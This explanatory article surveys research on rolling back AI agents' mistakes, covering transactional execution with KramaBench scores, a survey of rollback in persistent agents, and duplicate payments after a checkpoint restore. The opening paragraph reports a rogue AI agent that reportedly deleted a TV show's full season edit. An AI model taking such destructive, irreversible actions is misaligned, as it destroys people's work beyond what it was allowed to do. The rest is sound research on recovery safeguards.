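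All sides agree that the edit is gone and that Mastiff's backup failed. Lindqvist called that "the big problem", as KultureGeek's *The Challenge* reports in French. A working backup would have limited the damage, whoever or whatever deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's figure of several hundred days of lost work. The premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

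### Transactional execution for agents

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) applies the idea of a database transaction to an agent's steps. Its system analyses data in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the files with read-only code, runs an analysis and checks the result. If the check passes, the system adds the new files and conclusions to the task. If it fails, the system discards them, along with that part of the conversation, and retries up to twice.

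They tested it on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, against Claude Code running the same models:

| Model | Claude Code | Transactional agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The gain was 10.6 percentage points with the weaker model but only 3.2 with the stronger one. The transactional agent also needed more than twice as many coding steps. When Sun and colleagues left failed steps in the files and the conversation, the score on one group of tasks, those about the environment, fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This fits the AgentRewind results, where success also dropped when the system restored only the files or only the conversation.

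Their definition of a transaction includes outside actions, which the agent should roll back or compensate for as far as possible. KramaBench doesn't test this, because it scores the analysis, and the failed work that the system discards is in the agent's own workspace. The results are good evidence that an agent does better when it doesn't build on failed steps, but they don't show that it can undo a payment or a cloud deletion.

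### How rare rollback of outside effects is in research

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them offered any form of rollback, whether reverting the agent's stored memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, or undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues call the last kind "rarer still" but don't count it separately.

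The survey also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. AgentRewind has since published success rates, but only for restoring files and conversations. The survey concentrates on agent memory and doesn't claim to be complete, so it leaves out much of the database and cloud technology companies already use for recovery. The gap it describes is in connecting that technology to agents.

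An agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat an action it has already taken, a problem described in the survey. Suppose the agent charges a customer's card and then gets stuck, and the harness returns it to a point before the charge. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it charges the card again. The new request may be worded slightly differently, which makes it harder for the payment company to recognise as a repeat.

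Ding and colleagues propose recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result after a restore instead of sending the request again. The record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase it. Many payment companies also accept an idempotency key, a label that the shop sends with each charge. If a second request has the same key, the company returns the first result and doesn't charge the card again. The harness should derive the key from the order number rather than let the model invent it, because the model may choose a different key the second time.
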